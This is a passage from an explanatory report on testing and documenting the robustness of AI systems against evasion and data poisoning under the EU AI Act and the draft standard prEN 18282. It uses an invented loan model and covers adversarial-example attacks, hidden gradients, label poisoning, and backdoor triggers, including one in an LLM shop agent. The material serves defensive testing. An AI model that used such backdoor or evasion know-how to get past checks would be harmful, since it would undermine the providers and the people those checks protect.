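Controls outside the model can reduce the set of changes open to the attacker, whatever the model's weaknesses.

A lender can check the fields in an application against independent records, such as payslips, tax data or a credit bureau's file. In the three-field loan example, the attack failed once the applicant could change only the field with the smallest weight. Verifying every field leaves the applicant nothing to change, provided the records are accurate and the applicant cannot alter them.

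An authenticated scanner or camera can sign each image, and the receiving system rejects any file whose signature does not match. This blocks files altered after signing, however small the change. It does not help if someone puts a printed pattern in front of the camera or takes over the device before it signs the image.

Query limits slow an attacker who learns by trial and error. An applicant who sees only "approved" or "refused" can search for the lowest approved income by halving the range with each application. Seven applications are enough to locate it to within 1% of the range, so a cap of 40 would barely hinder this attack. A cap of three would only let the attacker narrow it to one-eighth of the range. Like caps on training records, query limits work only if the lender can tell people apart. Hiding the exact score also helps, since a score reveals more than a yes or no.

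Keeping the model private works well with adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD images made on an ordinarily trained copy, it was 86.0% accurate, compared with 87.3% on unaltered images. The attack works much better if the copy has had the same adversarial training.

Logs reveal near-identical applications and also preserve the original input for an investigation. They protect later decisions more than the current one, unless software checks the logs as applications arrive.

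A second model helps only as far as it makes different mistakes from the first. If 30% of altered scans fool each of two models, and 80% of those that fool the first also fool the second, then 24% fool both. If the mistakes were independent, 9% would. A system that combines different kinds of evidence, such as a scan and a blood test or a camera and a depth sensor, is harder to defeat with one change than two networks that read the same pixels.

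Human reviewers can focus on decisions that an attacker could have changed. When the applicant controls only the two fields with weights of 2 and 1, a change within ε = 0.1 can add at most 0.3 to the score. Staff could therefore review every approval with a score between 0 and 0.3, since any higher score would have led to approval without the change. No such simple rule exists for large networks, and attackers can make them give wrong answers with high confidence, so reviewers should also check a random sample of confident decisions.

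A fallback is what the system does when a check fails, such as passing a scan to a radiologist or a loan application to a member of staff. There must be enough reviewers to handle a surge. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make a smoothed classifier decline to answer much more often. An attacker could use this to flood the reviewers instead of fooling the model.

### Where these controls work better than a robust model

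For a lender, verifying income is usually better than adversarial training. It works against a misstatement of any size, including one made without a gradient-based attack, and it does not make the model less accurate for honest applicants. An adversarially trained model resists false incomes only when the misstatement is within the range it was trained to withstand. Adversarial training is more useful for fields that nobody can verify cheaply, such as the stated purpose of a loan.

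In a hospital that reads only its own scans, signed images and a second reading by a radiologist address more of the risk than a robust model does. Signatures protect against changes made in storage or in transit, and the radiologist may catch errors unrelated to an attack. The provider of an app that assesses patients' photographs of their own skin has more reason to use a robust model, because it controls neither the camera nor the scene. So does the provider of a face recognition camera in a public place, or of a model inside a product that attackers can take apart.

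Controls can fail too. A reviewer who accepts nearly every recommendation adds little protection, and a credit bureau's file may contain false data. The two approaches also work together, since a model can more easily resist a smaller set of possible changes.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

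| Test | Robust models | Compared with the same or a similar architecture | Compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

Comparing similar architectures is fairer, because the best ordinary model may be much larger or trained on more data. About half of these comparisons, though, use a related architecture rather than the same one. Only two robust models in the survey beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. New methods still tend to lose some ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports a modest loss and calls it a common trade-off.

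Other researchers attribute the lost accuracy to flaws in current methods. By using a larger network and training it for longer, Wu and colleagues raised accuracy on unaltered images from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. In a separate test, giving robustness more weight in the loss function cut accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 93.1% without improving robust accuracy. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of how a smoothed classifier can gain both accuracy and certified radius. These results show that many models lose more accuracy than they need to, but not that robustness can be achieved without any loss, because an ordinary network with the same size, data and training time might be more accurate still.

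Whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy depends on the data. Suppose a lender judges applicants on a single field. Applicants whose true value is above 0.5 always repay, those below always default, and anyone can overstate their value by up to 0.1. A defaulter at 0.45 who claims 0.55 looks identical to an honest applicant at 0.55, so no model can classify both correctly. Raising the threshold to 0.6 rejects every defaulter who lies but also refuses honest applicants between 0.5 and 0.6. If everyone who would default were below 0.3 and everyone who would repay were above 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would be both accurate and robust. Verifying the field would also remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

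Some papers rank methods by a single number. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses the mean of ordinary and robust accuracy, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacks. A provider can choose a more realistic share q and compare

(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × robust accuracy

On RobustBench, the undefended model scores 94.78% on clean inputs and zero under AutoAttack, while the 2024 record model scores 93.68% and 73.71%. The 2024 model has higher overall accuracy than the undefended model once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs, and the 2017 model does once they exceed about 15%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that every attacker is as capable as AutoAttack, so a hospital that fears a rare but deadly attack might accept lower clean accuracy even if a much smaller share of inputs were attacked.

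### Uneven costs across groups

An average fall in accuracy can hide a much larger fall for a minority. If accuracy falls by 2 percentage points for 90% of applicants and by 17 points for the other 10%, the average fall is 3.5 points, the same as Bunzel's smallest figure.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on some images than on others. Croce and colleagues compared three adversarially trained models with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 photographs, both clear and under heavy artificial fog. On clear photographs, the adversarially trained models were 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model. In fog they were 36 to 52 points less accurate, scoring 22.0% to 38.8% against 74.4%. Adversarial training did improve average accuracy across all the types of image damage tested, so the average alone does not show the loss in fog.

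These results concern pictures of animals and vehicles, and neither RobustBench nor Bunzel breaks accuracy down by groups of people. But people's data differs in quality and kind. If one hospital's older scanners produce hazier images, a robust model might lose more accuracy on that hospital's patients than on others.

In lending, the harm to honest applicants depends on how many of them are close to the threshold. Suppose the lender in the one-field example raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. If 5% of creditworthy applicants with long credit histories and 20% of creditworthy young applicants fall between those values, the young are four times as likely to lose a loan they would have repaid. Sending those cases to staff instead would replace most of the wrongful refusals with delays, though the young would still wait more often. Document checks can also affect applicants unequally, because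 a self-employed applicant may find it harder to prove an income than someone with a monthly payslip.

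## Testing a system and documenting its resilience

Article 15 doesn't specify a test or a pass mark, so a provider that has chosen its defences still has to decide how to show that they work. A harmonised standard would help, because once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft standard for Article 15(5) is *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies.

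### What prEN 18282 covers

The introduction, scope, contents list and many of the definitions are free to read. The detailed requirements are in the full draft, which national standards bodies sell. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs from €149.80.

The main clauses follow the order in which a provider would work. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

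| Clause | Subject | Example for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances and assets | Who can edit the loan records and the model file |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | Nobody compares labels with payments |
| 8 | Threats | A bribed clerk changes labels |
| 9 | Risks and their acceptance | The model refuses creditworthy people from one group |
| 10 | Measures | Label checks and dated copies of the data |
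| 11 | Testing and acceptance criteria | Planting false labels to see whether the checks find them |
| 12 | Documentation | A record of all the above |

Clause 10 covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws separately, with headings under each for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack. A lender working through these headings would notice if it could detect false labels but had no clean data to return to. The draft also defines "control", which the Act does not, as a technical or organisational measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time.

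Some of the draft's definitions differ from the Act's wording in ways that could change what a provider tests. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, but the draft's definition also includes data used at inference or retrieval. A false note in an AI assistant's document store would count as data poisoning under the draft, although it fits the Act's wording on adversarial examples better. A provider that used the Act's narrower meaning might check its training records and never test its document store.

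The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, but its definition of model evasion doesn't limit the size of the change. A provider should therefore also test for attacks that make large changes, such as an applicant doubling their stated income or someone sticking a bright patch on a road sign.

A note in the draft links cybersecurity risk to harm to an organisation, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The introduction does mention those harms, but a lender that relied on the note alone might count its bad loans and overlook the people it wrongly refused.

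The draft does not cover conventional security, although its introduction notes that such security still applies. Ordinary controls on who can log in to a loan database are among the best protections against poisoning through false labels. The draft's organisational controls are in an informative annex, so they are recommendations, not requirements. A provider therefore needs other security standards as well.

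The draft allows alternatives where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", provided the technical documentation justifies them. For example, a recruitment firm that cannot inspect the data behind a downloaded model might instead have staff read a random sample of the CVs it rejects. The phrase could lead to disputes over whether a technique that is merely expensive counts as unattainable.

### Progress towards a harmonised standard

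The public enquiry on the draft opened in May 2026. Comments were due by 15 July in Germany and 30 July in Denmark, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result. StandICT.eu's standards database entry, *Artificial intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft.

If the enquiry result is positive, the draft could be published quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that allow the delayed AI standards to skip the final vote in that case. Comments are then held over for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The measures were meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, but the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*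 gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

Publishing a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. EN 18286, on quality management, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, following citation in the Official Journal. EN 18286 can help a provider organise its tests and records, but following it does not show that a model resists poisoning.

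At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite prEN 18282 in April 2027, almost eight months before the high-risk rules start to apply to lenders. Until then, providers can use the draft as a guide, but following it gives them no legal presumption of conformity.

Other standards address some of the same topics. ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems, and prEN 18282 adapts its definition of data poisoning from a draft of that document. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) is EN 304 223, a standard from ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body. Its September 2025 version has 16 pages, compared with more than 50 for prEN 18282. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the published ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. A provider can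 use methods from any of these, but only a standard cited for the AI Act creates the presumption of conformity.

### An evasion test

Suppose a lender scores applications with a neural network and wants to know how often people who will default could get approved by altering their applications. The lender could calculate the worst case from the weights if the model were a logistic regression, but with a neural network it has to search for the worst case by running attacks on the model.

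The lender first specifies what the attacker knows. Its main test is white-box, because a former employee might have a copy of the model. In a second test, the attacker sees only "approved" or "refused", as an ordinary applicant would.

It then sets the budget in units a loan officer would understand. The attacker may raise the stated income by up to 20%, lower the stated credit card balance by up to €2,000 and choose any loan purpose. Fields from the credit bureau stay fixed, and the software recalculates the debt-to-income ratio after each change.

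The lender tests the network on 1,250 past loans that ended in default and were not in its training data. Without an attack, the network correctly refuses 1,000 of them. The lender attacks those 1,000 in several ways and counts a case as flipped if any attack gets it approved. The table gives invented results.

| Attack | Cases flipped | Cases no earlier attack had flipped |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 71 | 71 |
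| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 92 | 21 |
| PGD adapted to the lender's defence | 113 | 21 |
| Query attack | 64 | 5 |
| Transfer attack | 38 | 2 |
| All five combined | 120 | |

The attack success rate is 120/1,000, or 12%. A lender that had run only the first attack would have reported 7.1%.

A different sample of defaulters would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

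(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.12 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 10.1% to 14.2%.

The interval covers only sampling error. It does not account for a sixth attack that might have flipped another 50 cases, so the true worst case within the budget could be well above 14.2%. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future applicants. Past loans are an imperfect sample of those applicants because they leave out everyone the lender refused.

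The 12% also leaves out the 250 defaulters the network approved without any attack. Adding them to the 120 flipped cases gives 370 approvals out of 1,250 defaulters, or 29.6%. A report should give both figures, because a network that already approves most defaulters could still have a low attack success rate.

Results for small groups need separate intervals. If 100 of the 1,000 cases are young applicants and the decision flips for 20 of them, their rate is 20%, with an interval of 13.3% to 28.9%. The rate for the other 900 is 11.1%. The lender would need more young applicants in the test to measure the gap between the two rates precisely.

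### Hidden gradients and adapted attacks

A defence can hide the gradient from an attack without making the model safer. Suppose the lender rounds incomes to the nearest €1,000 before scoring them. An applicant who earns €31,400 is scored as earning €31,000, and a change of €10 doesn't affect the score. The gradient with respect to income is therefore zero, so PGD leaves the income unchanged and the field appears impossible to exploit. But the applicant can still get the score for €32,000 by stating an income of €31,500.

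To adapt the attack, the tester keeps the rounding when calculating the score but ignores it when calculating the gradient. The gradient then shows that a higher income improves the score, and PGD takes steps large enough to cross the rounding boundary. If a defence instead adds random noise, the gradient from one run is unreliable, so the tester averages the gradients from many runs.

Several checks can reveal a hidden gradient that the tester did not expect.

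| Check | Normal result | Sign of a hidden gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limits on the attacker's changes | Almost every case flips | Many cases never flip |
| Add steps and restarts | Success rises or levels off | Success falls |
| Run a query attack | It does no better than PGD | It does better than PGD |
| Transfer attacks from an undefended copy | They do worse than white-box PGD | They do better |
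| Try random changes within the budget | They rarely flip a case PGD missed | They often do |
| Count inputs with a zero gradient | Few or none | Many |

For the first check, the tester also has to let the attack change the credit bureau's fields, because some applicants' decisions may be impossible to flip otherwise. In the lender's results, adapted PGD flipped 113 cases and the query attack flipped 64, which is reassuring, but five of those 64 were cases that PGD missed.

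Passing these checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. The tester should also read the defence's code and ask what an attacker who had read it would do. Carlini and colleagues' experiments with AI agents that break published defences suggest that agents can now do some of this work, so cost is a weaker reason for a provider to skip it.

The last step is to attack the whole system. Suppose payslip checks stop 95 of the 120 altered applications, leaving 25. The attacks were not designed to avoid the payslip checks, so the tester runs them again using only changes that need no payslip, such as the loan purpose. Five more applications get through, making 30 in total. The success rate against the whole system is 3.0%, with an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%.

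### A poisoning test

In a poisoning test, the provider plants false records in an isolated copy of its data and training software. It keeps a separate list of them so that it can measure how many its checks find. The provider should insert the records where an attacker would, such as in a supplier's file or the label database, before any cleaning. The staff who run the checks should not know which records are false.

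In this example, the lender marks 300 repaid loans to self-employed borrowers under 30 as charged off. Its screening finds 180 of them and also flags 540 genuine records. The table uses invented figures to show the effect on creditworthy applicants from the same group.

| Training data | False records left | Creditworthy applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10% |
| Poisoned, without screening | 300 | 32% |
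| Poisoned, after screening | 120 | 24% |
| After dropping the affected source and retraining | 0 | 11% |

Screening removed 60% of the poison but only 8 of the 22 percentage points of damage, so a report that gave only the detection rate would make the defence look better than it is. The final refusal rate of 11% is slightly above the original 10%, so the lender needs to know how much clean models vary. If five models trained on clean data with different random seeds refuse between 9% and 11% of the group, the test cannot distinguish the final rate from that of a clean model.

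The lender should also measure how long staff take to block the source, restore the last approved model and find the decisions that the poisoned model affected. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete.

Testing with a single amount of poisoned data is not enough. The backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent almost never worked with 80 poisoned examples but nearly always did with 100. Testing only with 80 would have made the system look almost immune. The tester should therefore increase the amount until the attack works or the amount exceeds what an attacker could plausibly insert.

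The planted records also tend to resemble each other, so a filter that catches one is likely to catch many. Treating the 300 records as 300 independent trials would make the interval for the detection rate misleadingly narrow. A better approach is to repeat the whole test with different poisons and seeds and count each run once. Even if a planted backdoor fails in all 20 runs, the 95% interval for its success rate extends to 16%.

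A provider that uses a downloaded model can run a similar test by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model. The provider then sees whether its checks find the backdoor and whether fine-tuning removes it.

### Why a clean test cannot exclude an unknown trigger

A poisoning test measures how the provider's defences deal with poisons it planted. It does not show whether somebody else has already planted one.

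In the loan model with a trigger phrase, the planted weight has no effect on applications without the phrase. A clean model with otherwise identical weights would give the same answers on all of these applications. Testing both models on a million genuine applications without the phrase could not distinguish them.

Trying every possible trigger is not practical either. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 10 billion years. The trigger might also be longer, or depend on a date or a combination of ordinary phrases.

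Inspecting the inside of a model can help an auditor find backdoors. In the small loan model, the auditor would see a large weight on a phrase that no borrower uses. A large network has no single weight to look for, so searching for triggers and unusual internal activity can find some backdoors but cannot rule out others. The provider can truthfully state which triggers and methods it tried and what it found. To claim that the model has no backdoor, it needs other evidence, such as a trustworthy record of how the model was made.

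### Who decides what failure rate is acceptable

A limit on attack success means little without a description of the attacker. The lender could get its attack success rate below 12% by testing applicants who overstate their income by 5% instead of 20%. A standard that set one percentage for every system would also hold cancer detection and lending to the same limit, although a missed cancer does more harm than a bad loan.

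According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and its contents list has headings for risk acceptance and acceptance criteria. Its results feed into the provider's overall risk management, the subject of a companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). prEN 18282 does not set up a separate risk management system.

In practice, the provider will probably choose most of the numbers. Providers of credit and recruitment systems also assess their own conformity, so no outside assessor has to approve their choice before release. The provider knows its system best, but it has an interest in a lenient limit because it pays for extra protection, while much of the harm falls on people wrongly refused credit or a job because of a poisoned model.

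Standards bodies could limit that freedom, but they have their own problems. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the Act's reliance on them to EU product safety law. Technical specifications for products have usually concerned physical hazards, whereas what rate of wrongful refusals is acceptable is partly a political question. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

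A provider can make its own limit more credible by deriving it from the harm an attack would cause. Suppose 4,000 creditworthy self-employed people under 30 apply to the lender each year. In the poisoning test, the false labels that got past screening raised their refusal rate by 14 percentage points, which would mean 560 more wrongful refusals a year, or about 47 a month. If the lender decides it must not wrongly refuse more than 50 people before noticing an attack, it has to notice within a month.

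Refused applicants have no loans to default on, so the lender cannot use defaults to check the new model's refusals. It could instead run the previous model alongside the new one and compare how often each refuses people in the same group. This works only if the lender trained the previous model before the data was poisoned.

For evasion, the limit should apply to the upper end of the interval, not the observed rate. With a limit of 5% and 1,000 cases, the lender passes if no more than 36 altered applications succeed. If 40 succeed, the observed rate is 4.0%, but the interval extends to 5.4%, so the lender does not pass. Testing more cases would narrow the interval and might show whether the true rate is below the limit.

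### A documented justification for a loan system

Annex IV of the Act requires technical documentation to describe the cybersecurity measures and include dated, signed test reports. The table shows what the lender's justification might contain. Most of its headings follow clause 12 of the draft, and its figures come from the invented tests above.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | The lender retrains the model every month on its own loans and a credit bureau's data. Applicants see only the decision. |
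| Vulnerabilities | The model relies on stated income and loan purpose. Staff can edit repayment labels. |
| Threats | Applicants alter three fields. A clerk changes labels. An intruder alters the bureau's data. |
| Risks | People who cannot afford a loan receive one. The model refuses creditworthy people from one group. |
| Measures | Payslip checks, a second person's approval for label changes, screening, dated copies of the data, and a comparison with the previous model. |
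| Evasion test | 30 of 1,000 altered applications succeeded (2.1% to 4.3%). The limit was 5%. |
| Poisoning test | Screening found 60% of the false labels. An undetected attack would cause about 47 wrongful refusals in a month. The limit was 50. |
| Remaining risk | Attacks nobody tried, poison older than the oldest copy of the data, and collusion between two members of staff. |
| Instructions for use | Staff must not skip payslip checks, because the evasion result depends on them. |

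An authority reading this file should first question the figure of 47 wrongful refusals. It is based on the assumption that comparing the two models raises an alarm within a month, which the lender has not tested. If the alarm took two months, there would be about 93 wrongful refusals, well above the limit. The lender should run the comparison on the poisoned copy of its system and record how long the alarm takes.

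The file should also explain why the lender rejected stronger defences. For example, the lender might have considered training 251 models on separate parts of its data and having them vote, which would give a certified defence against a limited number of false records. If it found that each part contained too few defaults to train a usable model, the lender should include the accuracy figures behind that finding. Without them, an authority could not tell whether the defence was unattainable or just inconvenient.

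The lender should document its tests so that someone else can repeat them. The record should include the hashes of the model and dataset, the code and settings of each attack, the random seeds, and the cases where the defence failed. It should also name the software library, since Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack can be much weaker in one library than in another. The lender should record when it set each limit, to show that it did so before seeing the results.

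The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft has a heading for life cycle triggers, the events that call for new tests. This lender could run a short test after each monthly retraining. A new data supplier, a new type of model or a newly published attack on similar systems would justify repeating the full set of tests.
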